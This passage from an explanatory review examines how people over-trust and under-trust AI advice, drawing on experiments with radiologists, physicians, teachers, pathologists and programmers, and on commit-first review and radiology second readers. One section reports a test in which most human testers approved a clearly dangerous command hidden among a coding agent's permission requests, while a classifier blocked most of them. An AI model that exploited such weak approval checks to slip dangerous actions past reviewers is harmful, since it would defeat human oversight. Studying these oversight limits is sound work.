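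*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes how Wolfe's group later tested seven possible remedies. Two of them, having two people search together and forcing people to respond more slowly, resemble fixed review procedures, but neither improved the detection of rare targets. Detection improved only when the researchers inserted bursts of images in which targets were common and told people whether their answers were right. This also increased false alarms, so people may have become readier to report a target without becoming better at recognising one.

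*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* found that spreading test images with known targets through the session, and giving feedback after each one, also reduced misses. When people searched for two kinds of target, the benefit depended on how often each kind appeared in the test images. Planting known errors among an AI's outputs may therefore train reviewers to find similar errors but do little to help them find errors that nobody anticipated.

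### Rejecting an algorithm that is right

Other experiments found under-trust. In 2002 and 2003 Dzindolet and colleagues published experiments in which students judged whether slides of terrain contained a camouflaged soldier, with help from an automated detector. The students began by trusting the detector. After seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted even a reliable one, unless the experimenters had explained why it might err. The explanation made them rely on it more even when trust was unwarranted, so it could replace under-trust with over-trust.

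The 2002 experiments, with nearly 275 students, also compared automated aids with human ones. Students said they favoured the automated aids but were more likely to neglect them. Dzindolet and colleagues suggested that people expect machines to be almost perfect, so errors shock them. Skitka's students, by contrast, underestimated their aid but followed it anyway. Asking people how much they trust a system is therefore a poor way to predict whether they will rely on it too much or too little.

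Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey introduced the term "algorithm aversion" in 2015. In five studies, participants made or saw forecasts, for example of how well business students would do on their course. Some saw how accurate a statistical model's forecasts were, some saw how accurate a person's were, some saw both and some saw neither. They then chose whether their pay would depend on the model's future forecasts or the person's. Those who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it, even if they had just seen it beat the person. They lost confidence in the model faster than in a human forecaster who made the same mistake.

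The same three researchers reported a remedy in 2018. Participants predicted students' scores on a standardised test and could use their own forecasts or a model's. Many more chose the model if they could adjust its forecasts, and their predictions were better as a result. It made little difference whether they could move a forecast by two percentile points or ten. A cap on the size of overrides is a rule fixed in advance. Here it gave people enough control to accept the model while limiting the harm they could do to its forecasts. But the comparison group could refuse the model altogether. Where staff already have to use an algorithm, letting them make small changes might only add errors.

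In 2019 Logg, Minson and Moore found what they called "algorithm appreciation". Participants made an estimate, such as the weight of a person in a photograph, then received advice and could revise their estimate. The experimenters told some participants that the advice came from an algorithm and told the rest that the same advice came from other people. Participants moved about 45% of the way towards the advice if they thought it came from an algorithm and about 30% if they thought it came from people. The preference weakened when participants had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Professionals who made forecasts for a living gave the algorithm's advice less weight than lay people did, which made them less accurate.

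### Why the results differ

The experiments used different tasks and comparisons, which explains much of the apparent conflict.

| Experiment | What participants decided | Experience of the aid's mistakes | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skitka | How to respond to each event while busy with other tasks | Told that it could err; no marking of each mistake | Over-trust |
| Dzindolet and colleagues | Whether a soldier was present, and whether to rely on the aid | Saw it make mistakes | Under-trust |
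| Dietvorst and colleagues (2015) | Whose future forecasts would determine their pay | Some saw how far its forecasts missed | Under-trust after seeing it perform |
| Logg and colleagues | How far to revise an estimate | Usually none | More weight on an algorithm than on people |

Whether people see an aid's mistakes seems to matter most. A model that predicts exam results will be off by some amount nearly every time, so anyone who sees the results sees it fail repeatedly. Skitka's students could discover a mistake only by looking at the gauges, and they could skip that step by following the aid. Over-trust could persist this way, because people who do not check an aid have little chance to learn that it errs.

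A 2017 experiment by Prahl and Van Swol supports this explanation. They found no general tendency to use human advice more than automated advice, but after receiving bad advice, participants reduced their use of automated advice more sharply than their use of human advice.

The studies also differed in what they compared the algorithm with. Logg and colleagues mainly compared two outside advisers, while Dietvorst and colleagues often asked people to give up their own forecasts. A person can prefer an algorithm's advice to a stranger's and still give it too little weight. For example, someone who moves 45% of the way towards advice that is much better than their own guess is under-trusting it.

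In 2025 Qin, Lu and colleagues combined 163 studies of people's reactions to AI and human decision-makers. They concluded that people favour AI when they think it is more capable than humans at the task and do not think the task requires attention to an individual's circumstances. Otherwise, people tend to favour humans. Many of these studies measured attitudes or choices between advisers, so the analysis cannot predict how often a reviewer will accept a particular wrong output.

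### What a laboratory can measure

These experiments are strong because researchers controlled who had an aid and when it failed. Skitka could attribute the extra missed events to the aid because students with and without it faced the same events. She also knew the right response to each one. A hospital or permit office rarely has either advantage, since staff may choose when to consult a tool and may never learn that they were wrong to follow it.

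This control made the experiment less like real review work. Skitka's students had instruments that were always right, so a careful student could settle any disagreement with the aid by looking at a gauge, which the licensing official does not have. The aid also failed 12 times in little more than an hour. An aid that fails twice a year would give its users far more reason to stop checking. A one-hour session also cannot show whether someone who has used an aid for ten years has learned to ignore its mistakes or to recognise where it makes them.

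No one in these experiments risked a patient's life or a professional licence. The airline pilots were experts, but they were flying a simulator. Higher stakes might make people check more, but they might also make a reviewer afraid to overrule a machine that will probably turn out to be right. The pilots' and students' errors show that an aid can mislead people who have contrary evidence in front of them. However, the error rates are specific to those aids and tasks and are not estimates for current AI.

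## Experiments with people who review current AI systems

Radiologists, physicians, teachers and programmers have since taken part in experiments much like Skitka's. Researchers usually plant errors among an AI's outputs, or write the outputs themselves, and count how many wrong outputs the reviewers accept. Fewer researchers count how many correct outputs the reviewers reject.

### Doctors given wrong advice

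In the usual benchmark study, by Dratsch and colleagues (2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. They believed a new AI product had suggested a rating for each image, but the researchers had simulated the product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system credible, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, concludes that the wrong suggestions influenced more experienced radiologists less, but still influenced them.

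In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) tested 20 radiology residents on 15 fictional breast cases. The residents read written findings instead of images. Each case came with an AI estimate of cancer risk, which was right for half of the residents and wrong for the other half. Ten residents were early in their training, and ten were advanced and had completed a breast imaging rotation.

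| Reviewers | Decision | Correct when the advice was right | Correct when the advice was wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch: inexperienced | BI-RADS rating | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 points |
| Dratsch: moderately experienced | BI-RADS rating | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 points |
| Dratsch: very experienced | BI-RADS rating | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 points |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues: early-stage | What to do next | 77.3% | 45.3% | 32.0 points |
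| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues: advanced | What to do next | 90.7% | 89.3% | 1.4 points |

These figures compare wrong advice with right advice, so part of each difference is the benefit of being told the right answer. Suppose a reader copies the advice in a share *s* of cases and otherwise relies on their own judgement, which is right in a share *a* of those cases. Accuracy is *s* + (1 − *s*)*a* when the advice is right and (1 − *s*)*a* when it is wrong, so the difference is *s*. On this model, the inexperienced radiologists copied the suggestion about 60% of the time and were right in about 49% of the cases they judged for themselves. The very experienced ones copied it about 37% of the time and were right in about 72% of the rest. These estimates are rough because they depend on the assumptions that the cases with wrong advice were no harder than the others and that readers copied regardless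 of how sure they were.

The advanced residents hardly ever followed wrong advice, but there were only ten of them, and the experiment made wrong advice easy to suspect. The wrong risk estimates differed from the right ones by at least 33 percentage points. Residents also had to rate their confidence in the AI's estimate for every case, which may have prompted them to question it. The early-stage residents did much worse under the same conditions. In cancer cases, they chose the right next step 48% of the time when the AI's estimate was wrong and 92% of the time when it was right.

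Training in how to use AI does not seem enough to prevent over-trust. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) studied 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. The trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), names ChatGPT-4o as the AI. Each physician diagnosed six written cases and could consult or ignore the model's suggestions. The researchers inserted serious errors into three of the six suggestions for one randomly chosen group. According to Sánchez, that group reasoned less accurately than the physicians who received unmodified suggestions. Because every participant had taken the course, the trial cannot show whether untrained physicians would have done worse.

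Omission errors, in which a reviewer misses something the AI did not flag, may be as serious as following a wrong suggestion. Sánchez describes an experiment in which ten breast-screening readers from the UK's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. Because the comparison includes an unaided baseline, the whole drop can be attributed to using the AI. The sample was small, and the researchers had deliberately included many cases that the AI got wrong. Still, the result resembles Skitka's finding that students with an aid noticed far fewer of the events it failed to report than students without one.

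### A real AI with its own errors

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) used a working AI system that made its own mistakes, whereas most of these experiments used invented advice. In the study, 28 pathology experts estimated what percentage of the cells in 20 images of tissue were tumour cells, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with the AI's estimate in view. Half of the images in each session had a time limit. The AI was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

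The experts' estimates were better overall with the AI. However, in 7% of the assisted estimates, an expert who had been right without the AI was wrong after seeing a wrong AI estimate. An estimate counted as right if it was on the correct side of 25%, the share of tumour cells that a type of DNA test requires.

This 7% can't be compared with the radiologists' error rates because its denominator is every assisted estimate, including those where the AI was right and those where the expert was initially wrong. If the AI was wrong in only a small share of cases, even an expert who always copied it would have a low rate on this measure. The figure may also include changes that the AI did not cause. People who estimate the same image twice rarely give the same number, and a move from 24% to 26% counts as a change of answer.

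Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, but it made the resulting estimates less accurate. The experts also relied more on the AI when they had less time. Across all images, they gave the AI's estimate almost as much weight as their own earlier one, which Rosbach and colleagues interpret as anchoring. But weighting two independent estimates equally is often sensible, and here it coincided with better results. This tendency can therefore improve estimates on average while occasionally making a correct one wrong.

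### When the adviser is called an AI

Reviewers may react to the label "AI" as well as to the advice itself. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos tested this with more than 1,300 Greek teachers in a study published in *PNAS Nexus* in June 2026. Each teacher saw a student's work with a grade that was either too harsh or too lenient. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had given the grade and the others that an AI had.

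Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* reports that teachers were substantially less likely to correct a harsh grade if they thought an AI had given it, but corrected lenient grades about equally often whether or not they thought so. Megalokonomou suggests that people take strictness in an AI as a sign of competence. Younger teachers, those with postgraduate degrees and those who felt confident with technology were the least likely to challenge a harsh AI grade.

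The AI label increased what the researchers call the "grading fairness gap" by 22%. This is a relative figure and does not give the number of teachers who corrected the grade. Every grade in the experiment was wrong, so the experiment also did not test whether the label made teachers more willing to leave a harsh but fair grade alone. If the label had that effect, it would have reduced under-trust as well as increasing over-trust.

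The label made less difference in a medical experiment that Sánchez describes. The same incorrect advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert. The results may differ because the experiment with teachers compared the AI with a colleague of equal standing, while the one with physicians compared it with an expert. These results suggest that reviewers may over-trust any adviser who seems more competent than they are, and that they see an AI as such an adviser.

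In hiring, reviewers may not be able to recognise an error in a single case. In 2025 Wilson, Sim and colleagues had 528 people choose among job applicants with the help of a simulated AI. People with no AI, or with an AI that had no racial preferences, chose applicants from different racial groups at equal rates. When the AI favoured one group, people favoured the same group up to 90% of the time. The applicants being compared had equally good CVs, so a reviewer could defend choosing either one, and the bias became visible only when the researchers added up many choices. Requiring recruiters to check each recommendation carefully would not address this problem, because each one may look reasonable.

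### Rejecting predictions that are right

The radiologists also showed under-trust, which gets less attention. Dratsch's participants wrongly rated between 18% and 20% of the mammograms for which the AI had suggested the correct rating.

Physicians may also fail to benefit from a language model that performs better than they do. In a randomised trial by Goh and colleagues, 50 physicians worked through complex written cases. The median score was 76% for those with access to GPT-4 and 74% for those without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Sánchez points out that the trial did not test why the physicians gained so little. They may have dismissed correct suggestions, or never received them because they asked the model poor questions.

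*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) measures under-trust more clearly. In the first stage of the experiment, 1,501 people each judged whether 30 statements from Wikipedia were true. They saw a probability from GPT-4o and could search the web. The researchers had calibrated the probabilities, so about 80% of the statements marked "80%" were true. Participants earned 35 cents for each correct answer, could also win a prize for accuracy, and learned after each statement whether it was true.

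The reviewers classified 73.5% of the statements correctly, about the same as the 73.3% they would have got by always following the AI. They added useful information when the AI was unsure. For example, when it gave a probability of 50%, they were right 62% of the time. But when its probability was below about 33% or above about 69%, they were less accurate than the AI because they rejected more correct predictions than wrong ones.

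Participants also spent about 40% less time checking a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when the AI gave it a 50% chance of being true. They therefore seem to have relied on the AI too much and too little at once.

Both can happen because the work people do to form their own opinion is separate from the weight they give that opinion against the AI's. Suppose the AI puts the probability that a statement is true at 90%, and a participant glances at a search page and gets the impression that the statement is false. If such impressions are right 60% of the time, the probability that the statement is true falls only to 86%, so the participant should accept the AI's answer. But a participant who believes the impression is right 95% of the time will think the probability has fallen to 32% and reject the answer. The AI's confidence has reduced the participant's effort, but the participant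 has still given the AI too little weight.

Reviewers can reasonably check a calibrated AI less when it is confident, because they have less to gain from checking. But it is a mistake to treat the result of a brief check as strong evidence. Brief checks can also lead to over-trust when the AI is confidently wrong, because they are more likely to miss the flaw. However, Agarwal and colleagues estimate that the reduced effort made people's own information only slightly less precise.

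The study attributes the under-trust almost entirely to overconfidence. Of the statements that participants called definitely false, 29% were true, and of those they called definitely true, 16% were false. Participants gave about the right weight to the AI's probabilities but overestimated how reliable their own impressions were. An earlier study by Agarwal and others had attributed under-trust to too little confidence in the AI. Telling reviewers how accurate an AI is should help if they underrate it, but would do less for people who overrate themselves, who may need feedback on their own accuracy instead. Commit-first review could make their under-trust worse.

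Agarwal and colleagues also used their results to choose a rule for dividing the work. The table shows the accuracy they measured or predicted for each arrangement.

| Who decides | Statements classified correctly |
|---|---|
| People without the AI | 67.3% |
| The AI alone | 73.3% |
| People who see the AI's probability every time | 73.5% |
| The AI when it is confident, and people without its help otherwise | 74.8% |
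| The AI when it is confident, and people who see its probability otherwise | 75.1% |

In a second experiment with new participants, the result for every arrangement tested was within 1.6 percentage points of the prediction. The best arrangement was a rule, fixed in advance, that let the AI decide some cases without a reviewer. The rule worked even though the AI was far from reliable in many of those cases. Near the edge of the range it decided alone, the AI was wrong almost a third of the time, but reviewers would have been wrong more often.

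The rule depends on the AI's probabilities being calibrated, which the researchers could ensure because they had a large database of statements with known answers. They also treated all errors as equally harmful. If approving a false statement did more harm than rejecting a true one, the AI should judge fewer statements true on its own. The benefit of involving people may shrink as AI improves. When the researchers replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, they estimated that the best rule would still send some statements to people but would be only negligibly more accurate than the AI alone.

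### Approving what an agent is about to do

People who supervise AI agents often have to approve actions one by one. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, describes a test of how well people do this. A research company hired 1,053 testers, and partway through each session the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew that they were in a coding study and that someone was evaluating them, but not what behaviour the study measured.

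Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. Anthropic's classifier, a program that decides automatically whether to allow an action, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers refused six commands that the classifier had allowed. Blocking every command that either the tester or the classifier rejected would therefore have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests. The classifier's catch rate stayed the same, so the later commands were probably no harder to recognise. The drop in testers' catch rate fits the prediction that each request tires the reviewer. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late results come from different people. Testers who reached 50 requests may have been those who clicked through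 quickly from the start. They may also have learned that requests were nearly always harmless, in which case a rest would not restore their attention.

Fatigue cannot explain most of the failures, because testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session. Turan, by contrast, simulated a reviewer who starts out perfect and gets worse only after a certain number of requests. If Anthropic's figures are typical, standing permissions that just reduce the number of requests might bring reviewers back to a catch rate of only 17%.

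Anthropic sells the product that includes the classifier and published these results to explain why it was making the classifier the default. The testers were also not working in their own codebases, so they had no files of their own to lose and may not have known which folders mattered. Programmers protecting their own work might be more careful, but they might also be in more of a hurry to finish it.

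The published results don't include a false-rejection rate for the testers or the classifier in this experiment. Anthropic states that users in ordinary work refuse about 3% of permission requests. If the testers refused harmless requests at the same rate, their 5% refusal rate for dangerous commands late in a session was barely higher than their rate for harmless ones.

### Checking what an agent has produced

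Reviewers have more time when they check an agent's finished work, but they can still miss errors. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people with at least basic Python programming skills to complete six short tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others it contained a defect that made an automatic test fail, and in the remaining two it contained a "silent" defect that the test did not detect. The instructions explained that the test covered only basic functions.

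Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had a result (39%). In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was almost as high when they missed a defect as when they fixed one, so their ratings would have been a poor way to find the tasks that needed a second look. Time spent was a better indicator. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the defects they fixed and 5.8 minutes on those they missed.

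The researchers also traced how far each check got.

| What participants did | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Made some check beyond the required test | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed the other two defects in less targeted ways. In one task, the agent's code for calculating a customer's balance ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge might not have revealed the mistake, but testing a charge with an equal refund would have, because the balance should then have been zero. Some participants asked the agent to check its work without telling it what to look for.

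A fixed rule requiring one extra check would have changed nothing in 65 of the 71 tasks, because participants already made such a check. A more useful rule would specify what to check, for example by requiring a separate test for every requirement. Reviewers could still miss defects under such a rule. In five tasks, participants produced evidence of a defect but did not recognise what it meant.

More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed about 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. The teachers who were confident with technology also reviewed AI no better than the others, so familiarity with AI tools may be a poor reason to choose someone as a reviewer.

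After the first three tasks, participants learned how they had done. They fixed 51% of the silent defects in the second round, compared with 28% in the first. They were better at recognising what their checks revealed, but no more likely to make an extra check. Some said they had become suspicious after learning of their failures, and practice may also have helped.

A visible failure may also make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task with a failed test, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from just six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues consider it only suggestive. If the added care does fade this quickly, reminders that an agent can fail would have to come very often to have much effect.

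### How planted errors change the results

Error rates from these studies are hard to compare, partly because the AI was wrong so much more often in some than in others.

| Experiment | Share of AI outputs that were wrong |
|---|---|
| Goulas and colleagues | All |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Two-thirds of tasks, half of them with silent defects |
| Qazi and colleagues | Half, in the group that received errors |
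| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues | Half |
| Dratsch and colleagues | 30%, after ten right suggestions |
| Agarwal and colleagues | About 27% |
| Anthropic | One request per session |

Frequent errors probably raise the catch rate, as frequent targets did in the visual-search experiments. The programmers also improved after learning that they had missed defects. A catch rate from an experiment in which half of the outputs are wrong may therefore overstate the rate in a workplace where 1% are. The ten correct suggestions at the start of Dratsch's experiment had the opposite effect, because they encouraged too much trust in the later ones.

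The share of errors also changes how useful the reviewer appears. In the last 40 cases of Dratsch's test, the AI's suggestions were right 70% of the time. Based on the rates in the first table, very experienced radiologists who reviewed those suggestions would be right in about 71% of cases, slightly more often than the AI alone. If the AI were right in 95% of cases and the radiologists reviewed its suggestions the same way, they would be right in only about 80%, because they would still reject nearly one right suggestion in five and would have few wrong ones to catch. They might learn to reject fewer suggestions from a better AI, but the example shows that planting many errors can make human review look more valuable than it would be in ordinary work.

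The same choice can make the AI look more harmful to the people who use it, because they receive wrong advice in more of their cases. MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast-cancer screening with 105,934 women, used no planted errors. Sánchez reports that screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading by two radiologists, without a loss of specificity (the share of healthy women whom the screening correctly clears). The trial measured the AI's overall benefit but not how many of its mistakes the radiologists caught, and a system can help on average even if its users still accept many of its errors.

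Some results are hard to compare even if the share of errors is similar. The early-stage residents' BI-RADS ratings were right 57% of the time with right advice and 39% with wrong advice, a much smaller drop than among Dratsch's inexperienced radiologists. But the residents read a written description in which someone had already identified the important findings, while the radiologists had to find them in an image. Similarly, the programmers had several minutes for each task and a warning that the test was incomplete, while Anthropic's testers had to notice one bad command among many routine requests. The programmers' catch rate of 39% therefore does not show that people review finished code better than commands.

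The results also depend on how obvious the errors are. In *Looks Fine to Me*, the share of participants who fixed a silent defect ranged from 8% in one task to 75% in another, so different tasks could have produced a very different average. Anthropic chose clearly dangerous commands. Testers would probably have caught even fewer if the danger had depended on a detail, such as whether a folder had a backup.

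## Trials in which reviewers record their own judgement before seeing the AI's

Reviewers who see an AI's output first cannot know what they would have thought without it. In commit-first review, the reviewer examines the case and records a judgement before seeing the AI's output, then keeps or revises that judgement.

Recording a judgement first gives reviewers something independent to compare with the AI's output, which should help them notice when the AI is wrong. It may also make them less willing to change their minds, because a radiologist who has just typed "no bleed" may want to defend that answer. Reviewers who stick to their first answer reject more of the AI's wrong outputs but also more of its correct ones, which reduces over-trust but increases under-trust.

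### What clinging costs

Whether the trade is worth making depends on who is usually right when the reviewer and the AI disagree. In a yes-or-no decision, suppose the reviewer alone is right in a share *q* of cases and the AI in a share 1 − *p*. The cases that both get right count towards both shares, so

share only the reviewer gets right − share only the AI gets right = *q* − (1 − *p*).

When a reviewer who is less accurate than the AI disagrees with it, the reviewer is usually wrong. Anything that makes such a reviewer keep first answers indiscriminately will add more errors than it prevents.

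Suppose the licensing official would get 750 of 1,000 applications right alone, the AI would get 900 right, and their mistakes are unrelated. Only the official would be right in 75 cases, and only the AI in 225. If recording an answer first leads the official to keep that answer in an extra 20% of each group, the office gains 15 right decisions and loses 45. To break even, the extra share of answers kept would have to be three times as large when the official is right as when the official is wrong.

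That is possible if the official can tell a firm judgement from a guess. Recording a judgement may also improve it, because the official has to do work that is otherwise easy to skip.

### The experiment behind the claim

Much of the case for commit-first review goes back to *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), an online experiment with 199 people. Participants looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one low in them. They picked both ingredients from lists of about ten. A simulated AI correctly identified the ingredient to remove in 75% of the meals.

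Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others used one of three "cognitive forcing functions" meant to make them think first. In the "update" version, which is commit-first review, participants answered first, then saw the suggestion and could change their answer. In the "wait" version, the suggestion appeared after 30 seconds. In the "on demand" version, it appeared only if they clicked a button.

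The table shows how often participants chose the right ingredient to remove. The middle row follows from the other two, because the AI was wrong on three of every 12 questions. People without AI answered the same questions.

| Questions | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI right (derived) | 40% | 72% | 67% |
| All | 42% | 56% | 57% |

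When the AI was wrong, participants with forcing functions copied its choice of ingredient 48% of the time, compared with 64% for those who saw the suggestion immediately. On the full task, which also required choosing the best replacement, the rates were 26% and 30%, a difference that could be due to chance.

Buçinca and colleagues do not report separately how often people followed right advice. The derived row suggests that the forcing functions made people reject about five percentage points more of it, which would explain why total accuracy hardly changed. This estimate comes from rounded averages and could be partly due to chance. If it is accurate, the gains from rejecting wrong advice and the losses from rejecting right advice balance when the AI is wrong in about 21% of cases. With an AI that is wrong 5% of the time, the same people would be about four points less accurate with the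 forcing functions than without them.

The experiment also provides little evidence about commit-first review in particular, because the published results pool the three forcing functions, which did not differ significantly from one another. When the AI was wrong, people with forcing functions were still right much less often than people with no AI. If those in the update version resembled the rest, many of them must have found the right ingredient and then given it up too readily after seeing the AI's suggestion.

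Participants rated the versions with forcing functions as more complex, but their ratings of trust, difficulty and willingness to make frequent use of the system did not differ significantly. Later accounts nevertheless often mention that participants disliked the forcing functions. Across all the designs, though, people handled the AI's errors best with the ones they liked and trusted least. In Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, the commentator Riva suggests that professionals in high-stakes fields may tolerate such friction, while consumers typically abandon systems that impose it.

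Buçinca and her co-authors also measured "need for cognition", how much a person enjoys effortful thinking, and split the participants at the median. On questions where the AI was wrong, the forcing functions raised the share who removed the right ingredient from 8% to 29% in the upper half and from 9% to 26% in the lower half. On the full task, the upper half improved from 2% to 11%, while the lower half's rise from 3% to 6% was not significant. The researchers concluded that people who enjoy thinking benefit more, but they tested each half separately, which is weaker evidence than directly testing whether one half gained more than the other.

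### Later trials

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) isolated the effect of order more directly, in a study of 19 veterinary radiologists who used an AI tool to look for abnormalities in X-rays. Those who had to record provisional answers before seeing the AI's findings agreed with them less often, whether or not the AI was right. They were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. This is what one would expect if the radiologists were clinging to their first answers, since they rejected more of the AI's findings without getting better at choosing which ones to reject. The extra step did not make the task take longer.

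*From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial by Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), found that doctors who answered before consulting the AI did no better overall than those who could use it from the start. Seventy US physicians worked through written cases based on real patients, with a version of GPT-4 set up to discuss diagnoses. The AI-first group could use the model from the start. The AI-second group wrote their own answers using ordinary references, then pasted the case and their answers into the model. The model produced its own analysis and a summary of where it agreed and differed with the doctor's, and the doctors then revised or kept their answers. Physicians graded the answers on a 19-point scale without knowing which group they came from.

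| Who answered | Average score |
|---|---|
| AI-second group, before seeing the AI | 75% |
| AI-second group, after seeing the AI | 82% |
| AI-first group | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The paper's abstract gives 90% for the AI alone. The difference between 82% and 85% was not statistically significant, and the data are compatible with effects ranging from a 2-point advantage for answering first to an 8-point disadvantage. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the decisions that most affect a patient, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher. That difference was significant, but it was a secondary result with a wide margin of error, from about 1 to 16 points.

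The 75% comes from the AI-second doctors' own first answers, not from a separate group without AI, so their later gain includes any benefit of looking at the case again. Still, these doctors were willing to change their answers after seeing the AI's analysis. Their scores on the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 83.

The trial cannot show how much the order mattered, because the doctors who answered first always received the summary of agreements and differences, while for the others it was optional. The instructions also told the model to analyse each case before considering the doctor's answers, but Everett and colleagues saw signs in the transcripts that it had not, so the AI may have anchored on the doctors' answers. A hospital could prevent this by having the AI finish its analysis before it receives the doctor's answer.

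The researchers also did not plant errors or measure a catch rate. Doctors who answered first may have caught more of the AI's mistakes but scored no better because they also rejected more of its good suggestions. When the AI scores 12 points higher than the doctors do alone, sticking to a first answer too often lowers their scores.

An AI's explanation can also persuade a reviewer to abandon a first answer. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2025), 628 people chose the best of seven exercises for fictional characters. They were right about 30% of the time without help, and the simulated AI was right 71.4% of the time. One group chose first, then saw the AI's choice and an explanation of why it was better than theirs. When the AI was wrong, this group's final answers matched its suggestion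 59% of the time, compared with 58% for people who saw an ordinary explanation from the start. The group that chose first also felt less competent and less free in its decisions than the group that saw the same kind of explanation before deciding.

The researchers suggest that an explanation aimed at the participant's own choice was persuasive enough to cancel the benefit of choosing first. Another possible reason is how they designed the AI's errors. When the AI was wrong, it suggested the exercise that a model had predicted lay people would pick. Many participants would therefore have chosen the same wrong exercise unaided, and the measure of over-trust counts that as following the AI. When a reviewer makes the same error as the AI, recording a judgement first does not reveal it.

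Forcing functions also failed in a trial by Vejandla and colleagues (2026), in which 373 people judged the risk of violence in psychiatric cases. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026) reports that none of three forcing functions reduced the bias people took on from the AI's recommendations, particularly among people with a low need for cognition. Its summary of the trial does not identify the three, so the result is evidence against forcing functions in general more than against commit-first review in particular.

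The failure matters because people's unaided decisions showed no bias on a closely related task. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* describes an experiment in which 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts decided whether to send medical help or the police to people in a mental health crisis. With recommendations from a biased AI, participants chose the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. When the same AI gave a descriptive flag instead of a recommendation, they kept to their unbiased decisions. Changing what the AI tells the reviewer may sometimes protect good judgement better than changing when the AI says it.

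Making people write something is not enough by itself to reduce over-trust. Poonsiriwong's team tested warnings with 150 users whom chatbots tried to steer towards particular choices. Users followed 71.7% of the steered recommendations with no warning and 53.7% when a warning appeared at the time. When they also had to write a response to the warning, they followed 63.0%, not significantly different from either figure. These users wrote in response to an alert, without first judging the matter themselves, so the trial did not test commit-first review.

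### The second reader in radiology

Radiologists used a form of commit-first review long before current AI. In 1998 US regulators approved the first computer-aided detection (CAD) system for mammograms, software that marks suspicious regions, for use as a "second reader". The radiologist was supposed to read the whole image unaided, then display the marks and look again at those places. She was not supposed to drop her own finding because the software hadn't marked it. A "concurrent reader" instead displays its marks from the start.

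The second-reader rule is stricter than ordinary commit-first review, because after seeing the software's marks the radiologist may add suspicious findings but may not remove any. This protects against omission errors, since she cannot withdraw a finding just because the software didn't mark it. But for a given first reading, the software can increase, and never reduce, the number of healthy women whom the clinic calls back for tests.

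In 2007 Fenton and colleagues compared 43 US mammography facilities, seven of which had introduced computer-aided detection. At those seven, the share of healthy women correctly cleared fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, and biopsies rose by about a fifth. The share of cancers detected rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but that increase could have been due to chance.

In a larger comparison by Lehman and colleagues in 2015, 271 radiologists detected 85.3% of cancers with CAD and 87.3% without it, and correctly cleared almost the same share of healthy women either way. Among the radiologists who read images both with and without CAD, detection was significantly lower with it. If they had read each image as carefully as they did without CAD and followed the rule, the marks could not have made them miss more cancers. Some may have looked at the marks early, or read less carefully because they knew the marks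 were coming. Differences between clinics and patients could also explain part of the result, because the comparison was not randomized.

Reviewers in any field who expect help may put little effort into a first answer, even when software makes them record it before seeing the AI's. In a busy clinic, the second-reader rule could also be waived in practice.

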